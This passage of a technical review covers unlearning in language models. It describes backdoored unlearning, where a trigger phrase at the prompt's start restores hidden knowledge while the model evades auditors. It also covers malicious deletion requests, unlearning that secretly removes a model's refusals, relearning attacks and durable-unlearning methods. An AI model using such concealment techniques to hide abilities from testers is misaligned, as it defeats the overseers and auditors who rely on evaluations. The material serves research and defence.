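A dishonest developer could train a model to withhold certain material in every ordinary test but reveal it when a chosen phrase appears in the prompt. The phrase is a trigger, and the behaviour it switches on is a backdoor. The developer could then announce that the model has unlearned some books or some dangerous biology, and outside testers running the usual benchmarks would agree, but anyone who knew the phrase could still get the material out. Unlearning can also create something like a trigger by accident, as RMU seems to.

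A provider that only wanted to keep the knowledge for itself would not need a backdoor, because it could keep a copy of the original model. A backdoor is useful to someone who has to hand over or publish the unlearned version. Examples are a contractor that carries out unlearning for another company, or a group that wants selected users to have the full model under cover of a public release. (An honest developer may also want to restore restricted knowledge for approved users, but would say so openly.)

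The idea appeared earlier in work on image generators. *Erased but Not Forgotten* (2025) describes backdoor attacks on text-to-image models. The attacker links a trigger to a concept, and the trigger can still make the model generate that concept after it has been erased.

### Forgetting a text only when the trigger is absent

A preprint from October 2025, later revised, tried this on language models. Its authors had three aims for the backdoored model. Without the trigger, it should forget as thoroughly as an honestly unlearned model. With the trigger, it should respond like the original model. Its other abilities should stay intact.

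An attacker can build a hidden switch using the forget loss and retain loss already present in ordinary unlearning. The attacker copies some forget-set examples, adds the trigger to the copies and puts them in the retain set. The model is then trained to forget a passage when it appears alone but retain it when the trigger is present. This requires full control of the training, which a provider or its contractor has but a customer does not.

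The table gives the main results for seven-billion-parameter models. MUSE scores run from 0 to 100, and WMDP scores are percentages of correct answers.

| Test and method | Original | Honestly unlearned | Backdoored, no trigger | Backdoored, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harry Potter, word for word, NPO | 99.70 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 90.71 |
| Harry Potter, questions, NPO | 45.83 | 23.93 | 24.42 | 55.52 |
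| Harry Potter, word for word, RMU | 99.70 | 6.19 | 10.87 | 67.33 |
| BBC news, word for word, NPO | 56.25 | 25.27 | 0.82 | 40.69 |
| BBC news, questions, NPO | 63.70 | 56.58 | 51.76 | 58.94 |
| WMDP biology, RMU | 67.14 | 30.50 | 31.58 | 58.13 |
| WMDP biology, NPO | 67.14 | 22.80 | 29.07 | 38.65 |
| WMDP computer security, RMU | 40.68 | 27.90 | 29.74 | 37.90 |

The first row is the clearest case. Without the trigger, a tester would find no trace of the books in the backdoored NPO model, but with it the model recites them almost as well as the original does. A phrase of a few words cannot contain a novel, so the text must still be in the weights. Adding the same phrase to the NPO model unlearned without the backdoor left its word-for-word score at zero, so the phrase only works after backdoor training.

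The score on questions about the books is harder to interpret. With the trigger, the backdoored model scored 55.52, about ten points more than the original model ever did, so restored knowledge can't explain the whole rise. The same was true when Hu and colleagues' relearned models outscored their originals. The score measures overlap in wording, and the extra training may have brought the model's answers closer in form to the reference answers.

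The results on news articles and on WMDP are mixed. NPO had hardly worked on the news questions, where the honestly unlearned model still scored 56.58, so the score of 58.94 with the trigger phrase adds little. On the biology questions, the trigger raised the NPO model's accuracy from 29.07% to 38.65%, far below the original model's. Part of that rise may come from the wording of the phrase itself, which also raised the honestly unlearned NPO model's accuracy from 22.80% to 26.53%. The wording may also have affected results on the computer-security questions, where the phrase raised the honestly unlearned RMU model's accuracy from 27.90% to 31.55%.

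The reported results for RMU on the news articles are inconsistent. One set of figures shows only a small rise with the trigger, from 42.07 to 43.72, which would mean the backdoor failed. A printed results table instead repeats the RMU figures for Harry Potter in five of the six columns, probably through a copying error. Until someone repeats the experiment, this case does not support the claim that the attack works across methods and data sets.

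The backdoor also lowered the RMU model's score on a broad test of general knowledge to 54.02%, compared with 57.46% after unlearning without a backdoor and 58.48% before any unlearning. An auditor could not infer much from this drop, because ordinary changes in training settings can produce losses of this size.

The preprint's main models date from 2023. The revised version adds Qwen-2.5-14B, a 2024 model with twice as many parameters. After backdoored RMU, Qwen answered 34.57% of the biology questions correctly without the trigger and 69.78% with it, compared with 80.02% for the original model. The effect therefore persists at 14 billion parameters, but these results don't show how it would behave in the far larger models that companies now deploy.

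### Why the trigger has to come first

The team trained separate models with the trigger at the beginning, in the middle or at the end of the text. A trigger at the beginning restored word-for-word recall of Harry Potter passages to 90.71, compared with 1.47 in the middle and 0.45 at the end. The kind of phrase mattered much less. An ordinary phrase, a run of symbols and a request for careful reasoning each restored much of the text when placed at the beginning and almost none when placed elsewhere.

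The explanation that the team offers depends on how language models use earlier text. When a model processes the token at position $i$, it gathers information from that position and the ones before it:

$$o_i=\sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}\,v_j,\qquad \sum_{j\le i}a_{ij}=1$$

Here $v_j$ is the value vector of position $j$, the list of numbers it passes on, and $a_{ij}$ is the attention weight, the share of position $i$'s attention that goes to position $j$. The first few tokens, called attention sinks, usually draw a much larger share than the others, whatever their content. This happens partly because every later position can attend to them, whereas only the positions after a middle token can attend to it.

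In an ordinary model, the value vectors at attention sinks tend to be short, so the large share of attention that goes to the sinks carries little information. The team found that these vectors were longer in the backdoored model when the trigger occupied the sink positions. A signal placed there therefore reaches every later token at considerable strength.

This dependence on position seems to come from unlearning. For comparison, the team planted standard backdoors in a Llama-2 chat model without making it forget anything. In three of four tasks, the trigger worked at least 98% of the time at every position. In the fourth, getting the model to comply with harmful requests, it worked poorly at every position. The team argues that the forget loss gradually weakens the link between trigger and text unless the trigger is where attention is strongest.

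To test whether the sinks cause the recovery, the researchers masked them so that later tokens could no longer attend to those positions. Word-for-word recall with the trigger dropped from 90.71 to 0.14. But the trigger occupies the sink positions, so masking them also hides the trigger. That would remove much of any backdoor's effect, whether or not attention sinks were involved.

Masking also left about half of the trigger's effect in place on questions about the books. The score was 24.42 without the trigger, 55.52 with it, and 40.77 with the trigger present and the first tokens masked. Either the trigger partly acts through another route, or masking the first tokens itself disturbs the suppression. Masking the same positions in a prompt without the trigger would help distinguish these explanations.

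A different experiment avoids the problem by keeping the trigger visible and putting a few meaningless tokens in front of it, which moves it away from the sinks. Three tokens cut word-for-word recall from 90.71 to 1.41. The score on questions fell more slowly, to 42.05 with three tokens and 27.63 with seven. An unfamiliar trigger position alone doesn't explain the failure. This model was trained only with the trigger at the start, but recall was also close to zero in models trained with the trigger in the middle.

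The trigger's position affects who could use such a backdoor. A chat service usually places its own instructions before the customer's words, so a trigger typed by the customer would not come first. Someone who runs an open-weight model controls the whole input and can put the trigger wherever it works. A dishonest provider could presumably train the backdoor to fit its own service's format, though the experiments covered only fixed phrases in fixed positions.

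### Whether the trigger reaches material without triggered copies

The attacker adds the trigger to only a small part of the forget set, 10% in the main experiments. If the trigger brought back only those examples, the attack would only hide chosen passages. The attack would be more serious if the trigger brought back everything the model had supposedly forgotten.

The averages suggest that the trigger restores far more than the passages with triggered copies. If the Harry Potter test drew its passages evenly from the forget set, and the trigger fully restored only the tenth with triggered copies, the average score would be about 10. The team measured 90.71, which would require roughly nine passages in ten to be fully restored. Separate scores for passages with and without triggered copies would be better evidence, because the test might include more passages with triggered copies than an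 even draw would.

WMDP is a stricter check because the model trains on documents but is tested on multiple-choice questions, so the trigger's effect has to carry over from triggered documents to questions. With RMU, the trigger closed about 78% of the gap in biology accuracy between the honestly unlearned model and the original, when both of those models also got the trigger. With NPO, it closed only about 31%.

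The model may be learning to switch off the suppression rather than to recall particular passages. With RMU, a signal that cancels the disturbance in the activations would restore access to the whole subject at once. The team's measurements of attention are consistent with this explanation but do not establish it.

### Deletion requests as an attack

An outsider who doesn't control training can still influence unlearning by choosing what to ask a developer to delete. Researchers have studied this mostly in image classifiers, which sort pictures into a fixed set of classes. The results provide little direct evidence about language models, but they show that a deletion can do harm even when every deleted item is harmless.

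*When Forgetting Triggers Backdoors* (Arazzi, Nocera and Vinod P., 2025) describes a two-stage attack. For example, before an image classifier with ten classes is trained, the attacker adds a faint pattern to some cat pictures and some ship pictures, leaving all the labels correct. Because the pattern appears in both classes, the trained model gives it little weight. Later, the attacker asks for the deletion of ordinary ship pictures that don't contain the pattern. Unlearning them breaks the link between the pattern and ships but leaves the link to cats, so the model then tends to classify any picture with the pattern as a cat.

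They tested five unlearning methods on four sets of images. Before unlearning, the model put between 26.5% and 28.3% of the patterned pictures in the attacker's class. Afterwards, it put between 47.6% and 94.2% of them there, and the rate exceeded 59% in 19 of the 20 combinations of method and image set. Replacing the optimised pattern with random noise still gave rates of 75% to 90% after unlearning, so the increase does not depend on optimising the pattern.

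However, the attacker supplied about 5% of the training data, which is realistic for a small specialised data set but not for the trillions of tokens used to train a large language model. The classifiers were also weak in places. On one of the four data sets, the model classified only 39.6% of ordinary pictures correctly before any unlearning.

Better unlearning might not help against these attacks. In *Exploiting Machine Unlearning for Backdoor Attacks in Deep Learning System* (2023), the attacker contributes poisoned samples and harmless-looking ones that cancel their effect, then asks the developer to delete the cancelling samples. The resulting model matches one retrained from scratch on the remaining data, which still includes the poisoned samples, so even perfect deletion activates the backdoor. *Benign on Label, Malicious by Design* (2026) also reports a dormant backdoor that activates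 after deletion, across several unlearning algorithms and with all samples correctly labeled.

The clean requests that Arazzi and colleagues used may have a different effect under full retraining. Their attacker asks for the plain ship pictures to be removed, while the patterned copies stay in the training data with the label "ship". A retrained model would still learn from those copies, so the pattern might stay weak. The five methods they tested are all approximate and make the model forget ships as a class, so the experiment doesn't show what full retraining would do.

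An attacker can also use unlearning to remove a backdoor after exploiting it. Song, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Injection, Attack and Erasure*, design a trigger for image classifiers that works about as well as other backdoors and that unlearning can easily erase. Anyone who inspects the model after the erasure finds no backdoor. *Injection, Attack and Erasure* concludes that defenders would need to monitor a model and its logs while it runs, because a one-time inspection may come too late.

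Work on language models has so far focused on damage rather than hidden recovery. *Keeping an Eye on LLM Unlearning* (NeurIPS 2025) shows that a malicious user can write a deletion request that makes the model less useful to everyone else without attracting notice. *Towards Unveiling Vulnerabilities of Large Reasoning Models in Machine Unlearning* (2026) extends the idea to models that write out their reasoning, and aims to steer both the reasoning and the final answer. Its claim that no earlier work had studied malicious requests against language models overlooks the NeurIPS paper.

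An attacker may not need to manipulate the content of an unlearning request. In *Protecting Sensitive Knowledge Under LLM Unlearning* (2026), the attacker submits only legitimate requests and the developer carries them out properly, but the deletions damage what the model knows about a person or organisation that no request names. Unlearning often damages related knowledge, as RMU did with ordinary virology, so an attacker who can predict the damage can choose requests that harm a particular target.

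Screening submitted documents gives limited protection when the documents are harmless. *From Anchors to Supervision* (2026) proposes that users submit only a short description of whom or what to forget, and that the provider assemble the forget set itself. This would prevent users from submitting crafted text, but they could still choose harmful targets, which is all the attack on an unnamed neighbour requires.

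### Choosing where the activations go

A developer can also steer unlearning by choosing the direction toward which RMU and related methods push the activations. Li and colleagues used a random direction. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, asked what else changes when the direction has a meaning.

They build on the hypothesis that a model represents some concepts, such as truthfulness or refusal, as directions in its activations. To find one, they collect prompts that have the property and prompts that lack it, then train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The classifier's weights, scaled to length one, give the concept direction $\lambda_W$. For each forget-set text, they train the model to produce

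$$\lambda_\theta^f \approx \lambda_{\mathrm{ref}}^f+c\,\lambda_W$$

where $\lambda_{\mathrm{ref}}^f$ is the original model's activation and $c$ sets the strength of the push. In a variant they train the model to remove the concept from its activations instead:

$$\lambda_\theta^f \approx \lambda_{\mathrm{ref}}^f-c\,\langle\lambda_{\mathrm{ref}}^f,\lambda_W\rangle\,\lambda_W$$

The angle brackets stand for how far the activation extends along the concept direction.

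Pushing Llama-3-8B toward the refusal direction raised its refusal rate on harmless instructions from 3.8% to 100%, whereas with a random direction the rate was 4.8%. The refusal direction also lowered the model's WMDP accuracy from 58.7% to 31.8%, while its score on a broad knowledge test barely moved, from 63.8% to 62.5%. By these two standard measures, the unlearning succeeded, even though the model refuses everything a user asks.

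The variant that removes the refusal direction is more worrying. It cut the share of harmful instructions that Llama refused from 98.1% to 1.9%. A developer could present that model as safer because it had unlearned dangerous knowledge of biology and computer security, even though it would comply with almost any other harmful request. This version was easier to detect, since its general knowledge score dropped to 55.1% and its WMDP accuracy stayed at 38.4%.

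Other directions changed other behaviour. Pushing Zephyr-7B toward positive sentiment reduced the share of negative film reviews it labelled correctly from 82.5% to 43.9%. A direction taken from prompts that ask for a country's capital raised its accuracy at naming the capital when given only the country's name from 24.6% to 69.0%. The original model already reached 91.5% when the prompt included the instruction, so the direction seems to replace the missing instruction rather than add knowledge of capitals.

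Dang and colleagues use random directions as a neutral comparison, and in most tests they are neutral. But when Mistral-7B was asked to label positive film reviews after unlearning with a random direction, 93.2% of its answers were neither "positive" nor "negative". Some of the damage seen with meaningful directions may therefore come from the method itself.

Moving the activations on biology papers also changes how a model treats harmless instructions, probably because the retain set consisted of encyclopedia text. Nothing in the loss preserves behaviour on instructions or film reviews, so the change the weights learn to make to activations on forget-set text can affect those inputs too. A retain set with a wider range of text might limit the effect, but a dishonest developer would have a reason to keep the set narrow.

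Dang and colleagues acknowledge that their method may only mask the forgotten knowledge. They tested small models from 2023 and 2024, and they caution that their results do not show that a developer can control every behaviour in every model.

### What an auditor could check

An auditor who thinks to look can detect the side behaviours fairly easily. Testing a model on a hundred harmless instructions would show whether it refuses all of them, though the standard unlearning benchmarks include no such instructions. An auditor with the weights of both the original and unlearned models can also estimate the direction the developer chose by averaging the difference between their activations on forget-set text at the layer where unlearning acts.

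A mathematical result in *Beyond forgetting* helps to judge whether that direction arose by chance. For a random direction $\mathbf{u}$ in a space of $d$ dimensions and any sufficiently large $\epsilon$,

$$P\big(|\langle\mathbf{u},\lambda_W\rangle|>\epsilon\big)\le 2\exp\!\left(-\frac{(d-1)\,\epsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

The left side is the probability that the two directions overlap by more than $\epsilon$, where an overlap of 1 means they lie on the same line. With 4,096 dimensions, the probability of an overlap above 0.1 is less than three in a billion. If the estimated direction overlaps strongly with the refusal direction, the developer almost certainly did not draw it at random. The check works only for concepts the auditor thought to test.

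A hidden trigger is much harder to find. The attacker trains the backdoored model to match a normally unlearned one whenever the trigger is absent, so testing with more ordinary questions doesn't help. On the biology questions, the normally unlearned RMU model scored 30.50% and the backdoored one scored 31.58%, a difference well within chance for a test of that length.

Trying phrases at random is hopeless. Llama-2 has a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, which allows about $3\times10^{22}$ phrases of five tokens. An auditor who tried a million a second would need around a billion years to try them all. If 10,000 random phrases recover nothing, the auditor can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of all such phrases work, but up to about $10^{19}$ phrases could still work.

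Two of the team's findings make the trigger somewhat easier to search for. Small changes to its wording lowered word-for-word recall only from 90.71 to about 89, so an auditor does not need to find the exact phrase. The trigger also worked only at the start of the input, which leaves fewer places to look. These findings may not hold for other designs. *Trigger-Invariant Contrastive Unlearning for Backdoor Removal* (2026) notes that attackers on language models have moved from rare words to sentence structure and style, which are harder to spot, and that some backdoors survive further training.

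An auditor with the weights and the forgotten text could instead compute an opening that makes the model more likely to produce that text. But Diamant and colleagues found that computed text can draw knowledge out of honestly unlearned models too, so an opening that works proves only that the knowledge is still there, not that somebody planted a trigger. A short, natural-looking phrase that restored nearly everything would be more suspicious.

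An auditor could also run the declared unlearning method on the original model and check whether the result uses the first tokens in the same way as the suspect model. In the simplest backdoor, the value vectors at those positions differed from an honest model's even without the trigger. The improved version added a training term to reduce this difference, so attackers already know how to weaken the sign this check relies on. The term also lowered the score on book questions without the trigger from 29.03 to 24.42, close to the honest model's 23.93.

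According to *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization* (2026), methods for removing a suspected backdoor without finding it also usually require the trigger, a clean reference model or a lot of computing power. Defences built for classifiers rely on assumptions that an attacker can violate. In experiments by Arazzi and colleagues, a detector called Neural Cleanse never identified the attacker's class, because it is designed for triggers that point strongly to one class and theirs pointed to two. The best defence, which makes a model less sensitive to small disturbances in general, still left the attack with success rates of 57% to 71%.

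The relearning and held-out-fact tests are more useful, though they cannot distinguish an honest developer from a dishonest one. A backdoored model should fail them because it has to keep the knowledge in its weights, but honestly unlearned models tend to fail them too. For an auditor who wants to know whether the knowledge is gone, failure is the correct result in both cases. The trigger becomes a separate problem only if a regulator or customer is willing to accept suppression of the knowledge rather than removal.

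The preprint recommends that anyone releasing an unlearned open-weight model state whether they tested for recovery with triggers, and which triggers they used. This would help an honest company that suspects its contractor or its data, but it would not restrain a dishonest provider, which could truthfully report tests with every trigger except its own.

An auditor can avoid the search by running the unlearning itself, which takes little compute, and releasing the resulting model. The auditor would need the original model and a forget set that someone had checked for triggered copies. A backdoor already in the original model, like those in the work on image generators, could still survive the unlearning.

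## Attempts to make forgetting last

An auditor who runs the unlearning can rule out a planted trigger, but the knowledge will stay removed only if the method is durable. Most of the methods covered so far are designed to lower scores on ordinary questions, and further training usually restores the knowledge. RepNoise and TAR were early attempts to resist such training, but in Che and colleagues' tests, RepNoise failed to resist it and TAR ruined the model.

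Developers claim that newer methods make forgetting last longer, but such claims mean little unless they specify the attack used in testing, because a model that withstands 100 steps of further training may recover the knowledge after 1,000. Developers have tried changing the finished model, training a new model to imitate it, and controlling where the model stores knowledge during pretraining.

### Replacing the answer with "No idea"

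JensUn, which Singh, Müller and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Unlearning That Lasts*, trains a model to answer every forgotten question with "No idea". Unlike gradient ascent and NPO, it therefore gives the model a specific replacement to learn. The name comes from the Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD), a measure of how far apart two probability distributions are:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(P\,\|\,Q)=\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,M)+\tfrac12 D_{\mathrm{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M),\qquad M=\tfrac12(P+Q)$$

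$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and $M$ is the average of the two distributions. The forget loss is the JSD between the model's next-token predictions and the fixed reply, which the method repeats and cuts to the length of the original answer. The retain loss is the JSD between the model's predictions and the original model's predictions on the retain set.

The advantage over plain KL divergence lies in the first few training steps. Let $q$ be the probability that the model gives to the next token of "No idea". The total push on the model's token scores is

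$$2(1-q)\ \text{ for KL},\qquad q(1-q)\log\frac{1+q}{q}\ \text{ for JSD}$$

At the start $q$ is tiny. If it is 0.001, the push is 1.998 with KL and about 0.007 with JSD, roughly 290 times smaller. The retain loss exerts no push at this point, because the model is still identical to the original. With KL, nothing therefore counters the large forgetting update, and Singh and colleagues found that more training did not repair the damage to the model's general abilities. With JSD, both pushes start near zero and grow together, so the developer can train for longer.

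Their main test set, Less Prominent Facts, has 100 questions about five historical topics. One question is how many seconds the space shuttle *Challenger* flew before it broke apart. The facts are real, and Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small model from 2024, had learned many of them in pretraining. Each question comes in 15 rewordings, with and without three solved examples before it. The scoring favours the attacker, because a single correct answer counts as a failure to forget.

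By this measure, the original model answered 76% of the questions correctly and the JensUn model answered none. Accuracy on related questions that the model should still answer fell from 60.1% to 56.0%. A judging model rated the JensUn model's replies to general instructions almost as highly as the original's.

Singh and colleagues then trained the unlearned models for 600 steps of 16 examples each. They used either 200 questions on unrelated general knowledge or the retain set's 400 training questions, which cover neighbouring topics such as other space missions. Neither set covers the forgotten topics. The table gives the percentage of forgotten questions each model answered correctly.

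| Method | After unlearning | After training on unrelated facts | After training on the retain set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient difference | 2 | 51 | 53 |
| KL divergence | 1 | 40 | 51 |
| RMU | 12 | 14 | 24 |
| JensUn, 200 unlearning steps | 0 | 3 | 23 |
| JensUn, 400 unlearning steps | 1 | 3 | 3 |

The default version of JensUn, with 200 steps, fails when the attacker has the retain set, but the longer version withstands this attack. Doubling the length of unlearning barely changed the results for the other three methods, so length alone does not explain the difference. JensUn used a learning rate about three times as high as the KL method, which may have moved its weights further from the original. But gradient difference used the same learning rate as JensUn, and its model still recovered most of the forgotten knowledge.

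The longer version also survived quantization, the rounding of weights that restored forgotten knowledge in other models. It answered none of the questions at either 8 or 4 bits.

### Why so little came back

The strongest test of JensUn resembles Deeb and Roger's, which retrains the model on some forgotten facts and tests it on others. Singh and colleagues trained the unlearned model on the 40 questions from two of the five topics and tested it on the 60 from the other three. It answered 3 correctly after 200 training steps, 8 after 600 and 9 after 1,000. In a smaller test on the Salem witch trials, training on 10 of the 20 questions recovered 1 of the other 10.

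Nine out of 60 is 15%, about a fifth of the original model's knowledge. Deeb and Roger recovered at least 88%. They compared the unlearned model with an original model given the same extra training. Singh and colleagues do not report that comparison, but the difference it makes is too small to explain the gap.

The obscurity of the facts may be part of the reason. The original model gave each token of these answers a typical probability of about 17%, compared with 59% for facts about celebrities. Knowledge this weak may be stored in fewer places and be easier to erase. Obscurity alone is not enough, however, because after gradient difference was used on the same facts, training on text that did not contain the answers brought back more than half of them.

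The format of the questions also matters. Deeb and Roger's model had to choose among four options, whereas the JensUn model had to produce a name or a date. A model that retains a fact only weakly may still be able to recognise the answer in a list without being able to recall it.

The attack across topics is harder to judge because Singh and colleagues had only 40 questions for it, whereas Deeb and Roger trained on 628 facts and searched for the best training settings. If each step again used 16 examples, 1,000 steps amount to 400 passes over those questions. A model can memorise 40 short answers well before that, after which further training is likely to change little else in the weights. Training on a larger and more varied set might have recovered more of the forgotten knowledge.

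Singh and colleagues ran this attack only on JensUn, so they did not test how much it can recover after a weaker unlearning method. Their RMU results are also a reason for caution, because training on the retain set raised the RMU model only to 24%, while Deeb and Roger recovered most of the knowledge from RMU models on all their data sets. Either the obscure facts are harder to recover after RMU or training on the retain set was too mild an attack.

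JensUn did better than its rivals under identical conditions, so the method probably explains some of its advantage. Running JensUn on Deeb and Roger's facts, with their search over training settings, would show how much. The existing count of 9 successes in 60 is also small, so the true rate for similar questions could be anywhere from 8% to 26%.

### Directions that relearning restores slowly

In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested an unlearning method directly against Deeb and Roger's attack. They first asked why ordinary unlearning is so easy to reverse. They recorded the activations of Llama-3.1-8B, another 2024 model, on forget-set text and applied principal component analysis, which finds the directions along which the activations vary most. A few dominant directions accounted for most of the variation, and thousands of minor directions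 for the rest.

Unlearning with gradient ascent mainly changed activations along the dominant directions. Relearning often reversed more than 90% of those changes, but it reversed much less of the change along minor directions. The same pattern appeared with NPO and RMU.

Their mathematical model links the two observations. If the activations have variance $\sigma_k^2$ along direction $k$, the share of the unlearning change that relearning reverses after $T_r$ steps is roughly

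$$1-\exp(-c\,\sigma_k^2\,T_r)$$

where $c$ is a positive constant. Suppose an attacker has reversed 90% of the change along a dominant direction. Along a minor direction with a hundredth of the variance, the same training has reversed only about 2%, and reaching 90% there would take a hundred times as many steps.

Dominant directions represent features that many texts share, such as a general subject, so every training example changes the weights in the same way. Minor directions represent details of individual texts, so the changes from different examples tend to cancel. The formula assumes that training changes the network only slightly and that the attacker's text resembles the forget set. It explains a tendency but does not guarantee that minor directions are safe from every attack.

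Minor Component Unlearning (MCU) follows from this analysis. Before computing the forget loss, it subtracts the average activation direction and the strongest principal components from each activation $h$:

$$h \leftarrow h-\sum_{k=1}^{K}(h\cdot d_k)\,d_k$$

Each $d_k$ is a removed direction of length one, and $K$ is the number of removed directions, 32 for computer security and 8 for biology. The loss then rewards the model mainly for changes in what remains. The developer can add this removal step to RMU or to MLP Breaking, which trains the outputs of each layer's neurons to be at right angles to their original values.

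Xiao and colleagues also combined MCU with an older technique, CIR (collapse of irrelevant representations), which removes dominant directions from each weight update. They attacked the unlearned model by training it on 80% of the forgotten facts for 100 passes, then tested it on the other 20% and reported the peak of the smoothed accuracy curve. The table gives the average probability of the right option on WMDP questions, in percent, so random guessing would score 25.

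| Method | Security, before attack | Security, after attack | Biology, before attack | Biology, after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 57.6 | – | 64.0 | – |
| RMU | 28.7 | 54.6 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU with MCU | 28.8 | 53.9 | 28.0 | 48.7 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.3 | 55.8 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking with MCU | 26.0 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 57.5 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 20.2 | 37.2 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
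| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 31.6 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

The attack was strong enough to defeat ordinary methods. After subtracting the 25% expected from guessing, the model treated with RMU regained about 91% of the original model's knowledge of computer security, while the one treated with MLP Breaking and both additions regained about 20%. The facts and the attack were the same in both cases, so this is better evidence than JensUn's that the choice of method can make a large difference. Accuracy on a broad test of general knowledge fell only from 65.1% to 64.7%.

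MCU accounts for only part of the improvement. On its own, it lowered the score after the attack by one to four points on these questions, while adding CIR to MLP Breaking lowered it by 19 to 29 points. Adding MCU to that combination lowered it by another three to six. The test sets are small, with about 41 questions on security and 29 on biology, so a difference of a few points could be due to chance. However, MCU also improved the results on a set of historical dates and on the models Gemma2-9B and Qwen3-8B.

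The outcome depends on $K$, the number of removed directions. With $K=2$ on biology, the score after the attack was 36.7%, worse than the 29.7% without MCU. Xiao and colleagues chose $K$ based on how well the model resisted relearning, which makes the reported results look somewhat better than they should.

Sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a rival technique to MCU, trains a model so that small changes to its weights do not undo the unlearning. Combined with MLP Breaking and CIR, SAM did better than MCU on the security questions, keeping the score after the attack to 28.5% compared with 31.6%, but it did worse on biology and dates. One full row of SAM results is identical for the security questions and the dates, probably because of a copying error, so the SAM figures need checking.

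Xiao and colleagues also tested what they describe as a stronger threat, an attacker who has the original model and trains the unlearned one to reproduce its activations. On computer security, this brought the model unlearned with gradient ascent back to 58.6%, slightly above the 57.0% that ordinary relearning reached, but it brought the model with CIR and MCU only to 28.7%, below the earlier 31.6%. Such an attacker could just use the original model, so the experiment is useful only as a diagnosis. Xiao and colleagues did not test jailbreaks or quantization. Changing the model's activations directly might also recover knowledge it still holds, as happened with the checkpoints that Shone and Dunlap examined.

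### When unlearning stops at "enough"

Some methods put protecting the rest of the model first. Toufikuzzaman, Mousavi and Lee (2026), in *BLADE*, designed theirs for developers who receive removal requests again and again. It makes the model uncertain about each token of the forgotten text, but only up to a limit:

$$\mathcal{L}_f=\frac1N\sum_{t=1}^{N}\max\big(0,\ \tau\log V-H(p_t)\big)$$

$N$ is the number of tokens in the text, $V$ is the vocabulary size, and $H(p_t)$ is the entropy of the model's prediction for token $t$. Entropy measures the prediction's uncertainty and is at most $\log V$. With $\tau=0.7$ and Llama 3's vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, unlearning stops for a token once the prediction is as uncertain as a uniform choice among about 3,800 tokens.

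Before each forgetting step, BLADE takes three steps that repair the model's performance on the retain set. If that performance still falls below a set standard, the penalty for damaging it rises quickly, then falls at a tenth of that rate. BLADE changes only the weights that LoRA adds, called adapters, which make up about 0.2% of the parameters of a seven-billion-parameter model.

BLADE keeps the model stable. On the news articles in *MUSE*, its combined score for forgetting and usefulness stayed between 0.52 and 0.55, both when the forget set grew fourfold and over four successive removals. The strongest competing method's score fell from 0.58 to 0.02 after two removals. BLADE also held up well against rephrased questions, jailbreak templates and computed prompts of 20 tokens.

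BLADE did not resist relearning. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues trained the unlearned TOFU models on the forget set for a single pass and report that unlearning performance deteriorated. The attacker in this test already has the forgotten answers, and the team held out no facts, so part of the change may be new learning. They also ran the test only once per setting. They nevertheless accept that BLADE is vulnerable, and attribute this to training that stops as soon as the text is hidden, leaving no margin against later changes.

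With JensUn, forgetting withstood further training on the retain set only after twice the usual amount of unlearning, which also suggests that durable forgetting requires training past the point where the model seems to have forgotten. A loss that falls to zero at that point protects the model's other abilities, but it provides no further training signal to make the forgetting durable.

The adapters create a simpler weakness, because switching them off leaves the original model intact. Toufikuzzaman and colleagues list this as a benefit, since it helps a developer reverse a change. If the developer published the model with separate adapters, anyone else could reverse the change too. Merging the adapters into the main weights before release would prevent this, but it would not prevent relearning.

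### Copying outputs into fresh weights

All these methods start from weights that hold the knowledge. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested whether even perfect training of this kind would make forgetting last. They trained a model with 100 million parameters on one billion tokens each of English and Korean, with Korean as the ability to be removed. A comparison model with the same design, trained only on the English text, served as the model retrained without Korean.

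They then trained the bilingual model to copy the comparison model's predictions on both languages until the difference was close to zero. A tester who looked only at those predictions would have judged the models equivalent. Yet when they trained both models on Korean for up to 500 steps, the formerly bilingual model relearned the language much faster than the comparison model learned it. A second experiment, in which models had to forget multiplication and division but keep addition and subtraction, gave the same result.

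A model can match a retrained model's answers and still contain the forgotten ability, because very different weights can produce the same outputs. Tests that compare only outputs, including TOFU's Forget Quality, are therefore unreliable evidence of removal. For the same reason, a better forget loss may not be enough if it acts only on what the model predicts.

Lee and colleagues had also trained a copy that started from random weights. This copy relearned Korean about as slowly as the comparison model. The technique, in which a new "student" model learns to imitate a "teacher", is distillation. The student minimises

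$$\mathbb{E}_x\left[\sum_t D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_{\text{teacher}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\,\big\|\,\pi_{\text{student}}(\cdot\mid x_{<t})\big)\right]$$

where $x_{<t}$ is the text before token $t$. It receives the teacher's predictions and nothing else from the teacher's weights. If unlearning has kept Korean out of the predictions, the student has no way to learn it from them, even if the teacher's weights still hold it.

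A developer without a perfect comparison model has to use an unlearned model as the teacher. Lee and colleagues tried this with gradient difference, RMU and MaxEnt, a method that trains the model to spread its predictions evenly over all tokens on forget-set text. They then attacked each model by training it on the forget set at several learning rates, and judged it by the most successful run. In each case the student relearned more slowly than the unlearned teacher, and in some cases about as slowly as the model that had never seen the forbidden material. Because that comparison model received the same training, the result separates recovery from new learning.

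Distillation can't remove knowledge that still shows in the teacher's outputs. In the arithmetic test, the RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of the multiplication and division problems, against 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher, and the RMU student resisted relearning less well than the MaxEnt student. A teacher would also pass on knowledge if its top answer were wrong but it still gave the right answer a noticeable probability. By the same reasoning, distillation should remove a planted trigger if the trigger never appears in the training text, but this is an inference that would need an experiment to confirm.

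The price is training a model from scratch. To reduce it, Lee and colleagues developed UNDO (Unlearn-Noise-Distill-on-Outputs), which damages the unlearned model's weights instead of discarding them:

$$\theta_{\text{perturbed}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{suppressed}}+\alpha\beta N$$

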